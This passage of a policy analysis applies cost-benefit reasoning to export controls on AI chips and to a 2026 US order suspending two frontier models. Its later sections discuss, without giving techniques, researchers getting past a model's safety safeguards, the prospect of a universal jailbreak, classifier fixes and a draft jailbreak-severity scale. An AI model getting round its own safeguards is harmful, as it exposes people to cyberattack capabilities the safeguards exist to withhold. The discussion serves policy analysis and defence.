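Officials may have done a fuller analysis in private, and some of the evidence on military risk is bound to be secret. Data on the costs of controls are easier to publish. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment urged the government to collect better information about these costs, and it listed publishing the results as one option for reducing the burden on industry.

### Whose costs count

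Suppose that, of the $25 billion cost in the example, $10 billion would fall on the restricting country, $9 billion on its allies and $6 billion on everyone else. American law refers to the economy of the United States, so an official might count only the $10 billion. The restriction would then pass, because its $16 billion benefit exceeds the cost counted.

That comparison is unfair if some of the harm would fall on other countries. If 60 per cent of it would fall at home, the benefit to the restricting country is $9.6 billion, slightly less than the cost of the restriction. An official can reasonably count one country, an alliance or the whole world, but should count the same people for both costs and benefits.

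Even an official who cares only about national costs should estimate what allies would lose. An ally that expects large losses may refuse to join the restriction or enforce it half-heartedly, and either would reduce r. Countries outside the alliance can also respond. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that officials and journalists in some developing countries thought export controls were really meant to hold back their civilian industries. One expert warned that this belief could become a major obstacle to adding inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons.

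A calculation that counts only one country's gains and losses can leave out a much larger loss to its rival. In the model of the leader and the laggard, when the laggard starts at 10 and conflict is certain, the leader gains about 4 by blocking the transfer, while the laggard loses about 27. Whether to count losses to a rival's civilians is a moral question that can't be answered with the formula. It would be sensible to list these losses on a separate line so that decision-makers can see them.

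A successful restriction benefits the whole restricting country, but a few of its firms pay most of the cost. The government could compensate them, which would be fairer but would not reduce the total cost. Compensation might also make the firms' complaints reflect the actual damage more accurately, as long as the amount didn't depend on the losses they reported.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

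Sometimes estimates of the likelihood of instability are so far apart that their average means little. People then tend to argue about which side should have to prove its case. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described two camps in Congress's debates over export controls. One held that security must come first, and the other replied that lost markets and jobs weaken the economy, which can also harm security.

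The case for precaution is that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't take back a technology once a rival has it. Even the US-China Business Council's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, written from the exporters' side, accepts that controls on emerging technologies with security implications should begin as early as practicable.

People who put the burden of proof on those seeking a restriction reply that its costs can also be permanent, because new foreign competitors, such as the European suppliers of satellite parts, may outlast it. Bown warns that controls defined too broadly could lead companies to move research and production out of the United States, and that uncertainty about future controls could make them postpone investment.

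Since both sides can point to something irreversible, it helps to ask how much the government would lose by waiting, and how much by imposing a restriction that it later drops. Suppose that the P of 0.04 stands for two equally likely possibilities. Either the rival has no military programme that needs the technology, and P is 0, or it has one, and P is 0.08. Two years of intelligence work would settle which. The restriction costs $2.5 billion a year for ten years, and the other figures are as before. The net results, in billions of dollars, are:

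| Choice | If there is a programme | If there is none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict for ten years | +7 | −25 | −9 |
| Restrict now, and stop after two years if there is no programme | +7 | −5 | +1 |
| Wait two years, and restrict if there is a programme | +12 | 0 | +6 |

A temporary restriction is worthwhile here even though a ten-year commitment is not. But the result in the third row holds only if the costs stop when the restriction does. If permanently losing customers raises the cost of a two-year restriction above $7 billion, it would be better never to restrict.

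Waiting comes out best if a late restriction works as well as an early one, as the last row assumes. If the technology spreads in the meantime and r falls from 0.2 to 0.1, restricting in year two is no longer worthwhile, and waiting gains nothing. With these figures, waiting beats restricting now only if r is still above about 0.14 after two years.

The case for precautionary restriction is therefore strongest for a technology that spreads quickly and completely, such as a file that anyone can copy, when a short restriction would do little lasting commercial damage. If a machine spreads slowly and its customers are impatient, those who want to restrict it should have to produce evidence first.

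Justifying a restriction as a precaution still requires estimating a probability, even when the feared harm is enormous. If H were $100 trillion in the original example, the restriction would break even at a P of one in 800. Someone who wants the restriction would still have to argue that P is higher than that and show that the restriction wouldn't create a comparable danger.

As a compromise, the Office of Technology Assessment proposed a general presumption against controls that the United States imposes alone, but the executive branch could make exceptions if it reported to Congress on the reasons, results and costs. It preferred this to rigid limits because officials would sometimes face cases that no rule had foreseen. The presumption makes sense when buyers can get the technology elsewhere, but is harder to justify when one country is the only supplier.

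### Review dates and triggers

A restriction that is worthwhile today may stop being so. Suppose the government adopts the version of the example in which r is 0.5 and the benefit is $40 billion. If the other figures stay the same, the restriction stops paying when r falls below 0.31. Nobody can observe r directly, so the official should write down in advance which events would change the estimates:

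| Event | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| A foreign supplier offers a comparable item in the quantity the recipient needs | r falls |
| Ordinary products reach the performance threshold | r falls and C rises |
| Allies refuse to adopt the same restriction by an agreed date | r is lower than planned |
| The recipient gets the technology working anyway | r falls to almost nothing, unless the restriction still limits quantity |
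| Defenders have a countermeasure in use | H falls |
| The recipient starts a military programme that needs the item | P rises, so the restriction may need to be tighter |

American law contains a weak trigger of this kind. When the United States identifies a technology under Section 1758, it must propose that the relevant supplier group list it. If the group hasn't done so within three years, the responsible agency "may determine" whether to keep the American control, according to the U.S. Code, but the control doesn't lapse if the agency does nothing.

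A trigger can also work automatically. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting exports of the trained parameters of powerful AI models. It exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would rise as published models improved, without a new decision. The rule also limited how much computing power many countries could each import, and provided for annual reviews of those limits from 2028. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the government announced that it would rescind the rule, so the trigger was never tested.

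At a review, officials should compare the restriction's remaining benefit with its remaining cost, because lifting it won't recover what exporters have permanently lost. If $15 billion of the $25 billion is gone, the remaining benefit has to exceed only the other $10 billion. It may then make sense to keep a restriction that the government should never have imposed, though exporters who have lost their customers will find this hard to accept.

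The official also has to choose between a review date and an expiry date. With only a review date, the restriction continues until somebody removes it, so its opponents have to make the case for change, and officials who fear blame for a dangerous sale have little reason to listen. An expiry date means supporters have to produce current evidence to renew the restriction. If customers believe the date, it may also reduce the cost, since some will wait instead of designing the product out of their plans. But the recipient can wait too, so a fixed expiry date is a poor choice when the harm would be just as great after the restriction ended and nobody is working on a countermeasure.

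## The procedure applied to advanced AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. It also restricted the machines and technical help that Chinese firms needed to make such chips themselves. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

Advanced AI chips suit export controls much better than 3D printers do, because only a few firms can design them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that American law also applies to foreign factories through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods made abroad with certain American technology.

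### How the rules changed

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower connections but about the same processing performance as its best chip, the H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says officials put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but more memory.

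In December 2024 the department added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. It also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The January 2025 diffusion rule, which restricted model parameters, would also have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

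The new administration also changed its mind about sales to China. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, but agreed that summer to grant them. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, a much better chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the 2025 controls limited exports to performance that unrestricted chips had passed in 2020, while the equivalent year under the H200 policy is 2024. The policy therefore reduced how far the chips China may buy lag behind unrestricted ones from about six years to about two, though this measure ignores memory, which matters a lot for running models.

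A rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the new rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model parameters.

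### The harm the controls are meant to prevent

In 2022 the Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips to develop nuclear and other weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. CSIS describes the first aim of the controls more broadly, as cutting China off from the future of AI and high-performance computing. In its official statement on the November rule, BIS (2026) says that the rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The statement refers to threats to national security but doesn't name one.

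An official needs to separate two harms. One is that Chinese weapons designers and armed forces will use the chips directly. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* offers some evidence of this, citing a finding that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had been gaining access to chips despite being on an American blacklist. But a laboratory that runs simulations may need only a few thousand chips, and a control is unlikely to keep out so few when companies sell them by the million. China also had nuclear weapons long before it had these chips, so the official should count only the improvement the chips make possible.

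The other feared harm is that China will match or overtake the United States in frontier AI, and that this will shift the military balance. A developer needs huge numbers of chips to train the best models and serve them to many users, so a restriction can still slow it down even if some chips get through. This harm is mostly relative, since it depends on who is ahead. It is also the harm most likely to be confused with losing a commercial lead, because a strong AI industry is valuable whether or not there is a war.

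China can clearly adopt the chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Whether better models would transform the Chinese armed forces is much less certain. An army needs much more than a model, and it can do a lot with one that is a year old. Supporters of the controls therefore increasingly argue instead that frontier AI will speed up all other research, including research on AI itself.

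### Smuggling and overseas rental

Chinese firms have continued to get access to restricted chips by smuggling them into China and by renting them in data centres elsewhere.

The largest public estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China.

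Smuggling doesn't explain all of the mismatch. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which aren't restricted. Nanos and his co-authors infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion in 2026. The price is good evidence of the kind of server being shipped, but not of which sales were licensed, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure also depends on private data. Large-scale smuggling seems very likely, though its exact size is uncertain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges the current controls to be about as porous as CoCom's were.

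Renting chips is easier than smuggling them and has often been legal. After the first controls, the Chinese company iFlytek used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers. Data centres in Malaysia later became a major source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Parekh points out that the American government had largely chosen this system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import the chips.

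The November rule allows each data centre, or group of linked data centres, to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the limit would obstruct training on that scale at a single site. But a company could run a finished model for its customers by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites.

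The rule also leaves a gap for chips inside the United States. Export controls apply when chips move abroad or change hands there, but don't clearly cover renting them over the internet. Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented compute. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but says the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

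Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, went on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after reports that the Commerce Department had stalled the decision for months. But the new rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for some data centres.

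### China's own chips

The controls on chipmaking tools seem to have worked better than those on chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, reports that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in several kinds of fabrication equipment in 2025, but that lithography remained one of their weakest areas and they lost some share in tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips. A factory needs all of these tools, so rapid progress in the others may not help much until lithography improves.

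Critics of the 2022 controls often cite Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released less than a year after they took effect. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, although the controls were supposed to keep China from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres. The phone proved that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips in useful numbers. But analysts had already found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the controls, so SMIC didn't develop the process because of them. The phone also didn't show that China could make enough large AI chips to replace Nvidia's.

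Allied cooperation matters a great deal for controls on chipmaking tools, because American firms are not the only suppliers. After earlier American restrictions, targeted Chinese companies bought more machines from ASML, and the Dutch government limited those sales only after years of pressure. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão used a model to estimate that coordinated controls reduce the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone.

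### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the compute gap, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. Under a transactional policy, the United States would let Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would stop smuggling and unlicensed remote access, and withdraw the H200 licences.

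| Year and state of Chinese chip production | Gap under the transactional policy | Gap under strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7x | 12x |
| 2030, production grows slowly | 5x | 17x |
| 2030, production grows quickly | 3x | 5x |

Rhodium Group says that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap between American and Chinese compute, from 6x to 12x. If American compute is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would halve China's compute. Smuggling, rental and the H200 licences would therefore supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 without strict enforcement. An official who assessed only the written rules would badly overestimate the delay they cause.

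The official still has to convert the compute gap into a delay. The formula used earlier for falling training costs implies that the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap. Suppose a sixfold gap corresponds to a lag of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023. Each doubling of the gap then adds 2.7 months. Compared with the transactional policy, strict enforcement would add about two months to the lag in 2027. In 2030 it would add about five months if Chinese production grows slowly and about two if it grows quickly.

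These estimates are crude because they attribute the whole lag to compute, although Chinese developers also have less money, and assume that Chinese firms will keep learning from the outputs of American models as easily as before. American companies are now trying to prevent that, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the combined pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Still, stricter enforcement would probably gain some months, not several years.

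The table also shows that the effect of strict enforcement depends heavily on whether the controls speed up Chinese production. Rhodium Group varies production separately from American policy, but strict enforcement could speed it up by forcing Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. If production grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy, the 2030 gap is 5x in both cases. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a wider gap for a few years, but in 2030 China would have the same relative amount of compute and a much stronger chip industry than under the transactional policy.

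### Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitutes

Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35 per cent of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). That is a fast rise, but both years came after the 2022 controls, so comparing them can't show how much of it the controls caused.

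Jin and colleagues found signs of a similar response in software. They counted how often developers copied code repositories related to large language models, a first step towards modifying the code. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards techniques that save compute, such as compressing models. Jin and colleagues treat these as associations. Chinese companies were releasing popular open models in the same period, so developers would probably have copied more code anyway.

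If the controls did encourage Chinese firms to publish their models, they harmed security as well as commercial interests, because the models also reach groups that the controls were not aimed at.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the science behind Chinese patents and finds that China produced 1 per cent of it in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025. China's share passed America's in 2021, the year before the chip controls. This data covers all patents, so it is weak evidence about chips, but it suggests a long trend that no single American policy explains.

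The reply shows that the Chinese government wanted domestic chips even without the controls. It is less convincing about Chinese companies, which had good reasons to keep buying better foreign equipment whatever their government wanted. Once they could lose their suppliers overnight, they had their own reason to buy Chinese equipment and help local toolmakers improve. The controls therefore probably sped up substitution, though there is no reliable estimate of how much. The effect should be strongest for tools that Chinese firms could nearly make already, and weakest for advanced lithography, which they have been unable to replace despite wanting to.

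### What the controls cost American firms

The most careful study of the cost is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It compares American firms whose Chinese customers had gone on a US export control list with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Its stock market sample has 156 affected suppliers and 250 additions to the list between 2010 and 2022.

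Affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than expected from overall market movements. The average loss in market value was $857 million, and the total was $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, but investment in plant and equipment did not fall significantly. Affected firms found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. They also ended more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell to listed firms. The listed Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers.

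The $130 billion is a loss of market value, so it already includes many years of expected profits and an official shouldn't multiply it by the length of the restriction. It also doesn't measure the cost of the AI chip controls, because the study covers all kinds of listed customers and its stock market sample ends only months after the first chip rule. The chip rules could cost more because they cover a whole country. But unlike the sellers of most products in the study, Nvidia can sell chips barred from China to other buyers when chips are scarce, so the United States loses little. The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China, and the sudden licence requirement in 2025 left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

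Some of the business American firms lose goes to other countries. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study which found that US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent while other suppliers sold more. Klement concludes that the bans merely redirected profits. This fits ordinary chips and equipment well, but it is too strong for the most advanced chips, because China had no equivalent foreign supplier for them.

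China can also retaliate. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use comes from China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, days after the United States had extended its Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments then suspended both measures as part of a trade truce. CSIS notes that the United States had not previously treated export controls as bargaining chips. Doing so gives rivals that want a control removed a reason to threaten measures of their own.

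### Whether a short lead is decisive

For most technologies, a gain of a few months would hardly justify these costs. The strongest supporters of the controls think AI is different because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. AI companies already do this to some extent. Rhodium Group says full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near.

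According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead, and that delay in tightening the controls could give that lead to China. They also cite safety, arguing that if full self-improvement is dangerous enough that American companies should slow down, those companies can reasonably do so only if China slows down too. On this view, a longer lead is valuable partly because the United States could use some of it to proceed more cautiously.

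Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who favour sales regard self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. They expect tighter controls to push China towards self-reliance, when sales could keep it dependent on American compute. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

A simple calculation shows why they disagree about the value of a few months. Suppose the leader reaches full self-improvement six months before its rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. It will make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival speeds up. If its research goes only 1.5 times as fast, it will make nine months' worth, only three months more than it would have made anyway.

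Even the tenfold case doesn't prove that the lead is decisive. A rival six months behind on the same path will eventually get the same capabilities. For the lead to be decisive, the leader has to use those six months to do something the rival can't undo, such as finding a way to destroy the rival's nuclear forces or block their retaliation. It also has to keep the rival from stealing the model.

The case for controls also assumes that AI self-improvement depends heavily on compute. If AI researchers must test each idea on thousands of chips, a country with a twelfth of the compute will fall behind, but waiting for test results will slow the leader too. If a few thousand chips are enough, progress could be much faster, but China already has that many, so the controls would do little to stop China. The case is strongest between these extremes, where self-improvement is fast but a large stock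 of chips makes it much faster.

The argument for dependence also has weaknesses. The Chinese government has been discouraging its firms from relying on American chips even when the United States allows sales, and American firms will oppose a cutoff more strongly as their revenue from China grows.

### The estimates each side needs

One way to compare the two sides is to calculate the break-even probability, C / (H × r). The New York Fed's $130 billion is a rough stand-in for C, and the other figures here are invented. In one case, the controls delay China by five months out of about eight years of exposure, so r is 0.05, and the harm, H, is $2 trillion. Someone who thinks the lead compounds might put H at $20 trillion and r at 0.5, because the delay would cover the months that matter most.

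| Assumptions | H | r | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual effects | $2 trillion | 0.05 | 130 per cent, so the controls always fail |
| The delay covers a critical period | $2 trillion | 0.5 | 13 per cent |
| The harm is ten times as large | $20 trillion | 0.05 | 13 per cent |
| Both | $20 trillion | 0.5 | 1.3 per cent |

Supporters who accept these costs therefore have to argue that r or H is well above its value in the gradual case. Evidence that China would misuse advanced AI only raises P, and in the first row no value of P is high enough. Supporters could also argue that the estimate of C is too high. If other buyers would take nearly all the chips that China doesn't get, and C is $13 billion, every break-even figure falls to a tenth of its original value. The controls could then be worthwhile even if AI's effects are gradual, provided that P is above 13 per cent.

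Opponents of the controls can accept a large H if they show that r is close to zero because smuggling, rental and Chinese production make up for the restricted chips. They can also raise C by counting lost leverage and the long-term effect of a stronger Chinese chip industry. But they can't consistently argue that the controls hardly reduce China's supply and are also forcing China to replace it, unless they mean that the controls forced China to do so earlier but hardly reduce its supply now, or that Chinese firms are responding to the fear of future controls.

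Belief in a decisive lead also raises the cost of the controls. If Chinese leaders share that belief, they may see a successful restriction as a threat to China's ability to defend itself. Copeland's theory implies that they would then have more reason to act before the restriction takes full effect. The concern about Taiwan is one version of this risk.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. This is reasonable if AI's effects are gradual. But if a lead of a few months could determine which country leads in the long run, controls that only delay China might be enough.

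Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. Such a policy could be worse than both. There would be enough new restrictions for Chinese companies to keep investing in substitutes, while smuggled, rented and licensed chips would keep shortening the delay the restrictions were meant to cause.

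## The procedure applied to access to frontier AI models

People who use a frontier model over the internet can lose access within hours, whereas someone who has bought an AI chip can keep using it after the rules change. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

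### From release to recall and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and its safeguards blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders who search their own software for flaws.

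Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had switched them off by about 10 p.m.

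On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), though their foreign employees could use the model too. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### The harm the government feared

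David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave much of the public explanation. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that this made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a second reason, concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, said there was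 no basis for linking it with China.

The fear that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards and the fear of Chinese access call for different restrictions. A way around the safeguards could help any attacker, including an American, so a ban based on nationality is poorly suited to that risk. The risk also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos, whose vetted users had little need to get around safeguards. Fear of Chinese access explains the Mythos ban better, but officials could have addressed it by removing particular organisations from the list of vetted users.

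In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not identify any such use, and that the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Axios reports that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. Most of the people the order newly excluded were therefore from friendly or neutral countries, and the shutdown also excluded Americans.

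The dates, the text of the letter and the shutdown are well documented, but the danger is not. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Officials published no evidence of a harmful attack and did not explain what standard a model had to meet.

This silence encouraged suspicion that the order was political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.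 An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, but a source familiar with the government's thinking also criticized the company's conduct, complaining of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

There is also evidence of a real security concern. According to the Washington Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, although it had no comparable feud with the administration. Officials may have been worried about the models and also more willing to punish a company they disliked.

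### What the models added to the danger

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster with existing tools, and a 12 per cent chance with a new model. The model's marginal risk is then 2 percentage points. An official who attributed all 12 points to the model would be including the 10 that exist without it.

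Anthropic argued that the bypass Amazon found posed almost no marginal risk. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, foreign availability was already high, and the order could not keep that ability from anyone. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted the order lifted. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

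However, this argument covers only the bypass that Amazon found. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also thinks somebody will probably find a "universal jailbreak" eventually, a single method that unlocks a wide range of the abilities a model's safeguards block. Anyone with such a method could use Fable much as if it were Mythos, and the marginal risk would be far higher. Before Fable's release, government, outside and company testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. An official on 12 June needed to consider whether Amazon's discovery made one much more likely than those tests had suggested.

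The official also had to consider how soon foreigners could get the same abilities elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by six to seven months, so even a permanent ban might have delayed foreign attackers by little more than half a year. 18 days is about a tenth of that.

### Whether the order could hold

While it lasted, the shutdown worked better than most export controls because customers never receive a copy of a hosted model, so they have nothing to smuggle or resell. The order would probably have been easier to evade if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, because an attacker could have lied about their nationality or borrowed an American's account.

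The legal basis was less secure. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might treat as exports:

- **The model's parameters.** These fit the law best, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on parameters would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a restricted item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
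- **Any use of the model.** This is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. That gap is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

The rules apply to foreigners inside the United States only if technology is "released" to them. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a customer's question may not count as a release, since the customer never sees the model's parameters or code. The department could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers. But the rules on releases exclude software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

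Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made a similar argument when it sued the government on 23 June. An official who relies on a doubtful power should allow for the chance that a court will end the restriction early. That chance lowers r, the share of the harm that the restriction would avert.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Far fewer defenders used Mythos, but their loss of access mattered more for security. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Just Security) recounts that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. The European Union negotiated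 for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, then lost that access within days.

Cutting off defenders can cancel the benefit of cutting off attackers. If a shutdown delays both the attackers' capability and the defenders' countermeasure by 18 days, the exposure period starts later but is just as long. Some allies also waited longer than American organisations, which began to get Mythos back after 26 June. Anthropic was still arranging access for its international partners on 30 June.

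The order also damaged trust. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order as a reason not to depend on one supplier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to worry the administration much. The order may have strengthened the case for the EU's plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which the EU had already launched.

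Suppose the shutdown cost everyone who lost access a total of $1 billion, and a major cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The shutdown was then worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least one percentage point in 18 days. At that rate, leaving Fable and Mythos available for a year would have about an 18 per cent chance of causing a major attack. Someone who thought a universal jailbreak was imminent might believe that, but it is hard to believe based on a bypass that exposed only capabilities that weaker models already had.

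### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

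Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools,
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with,
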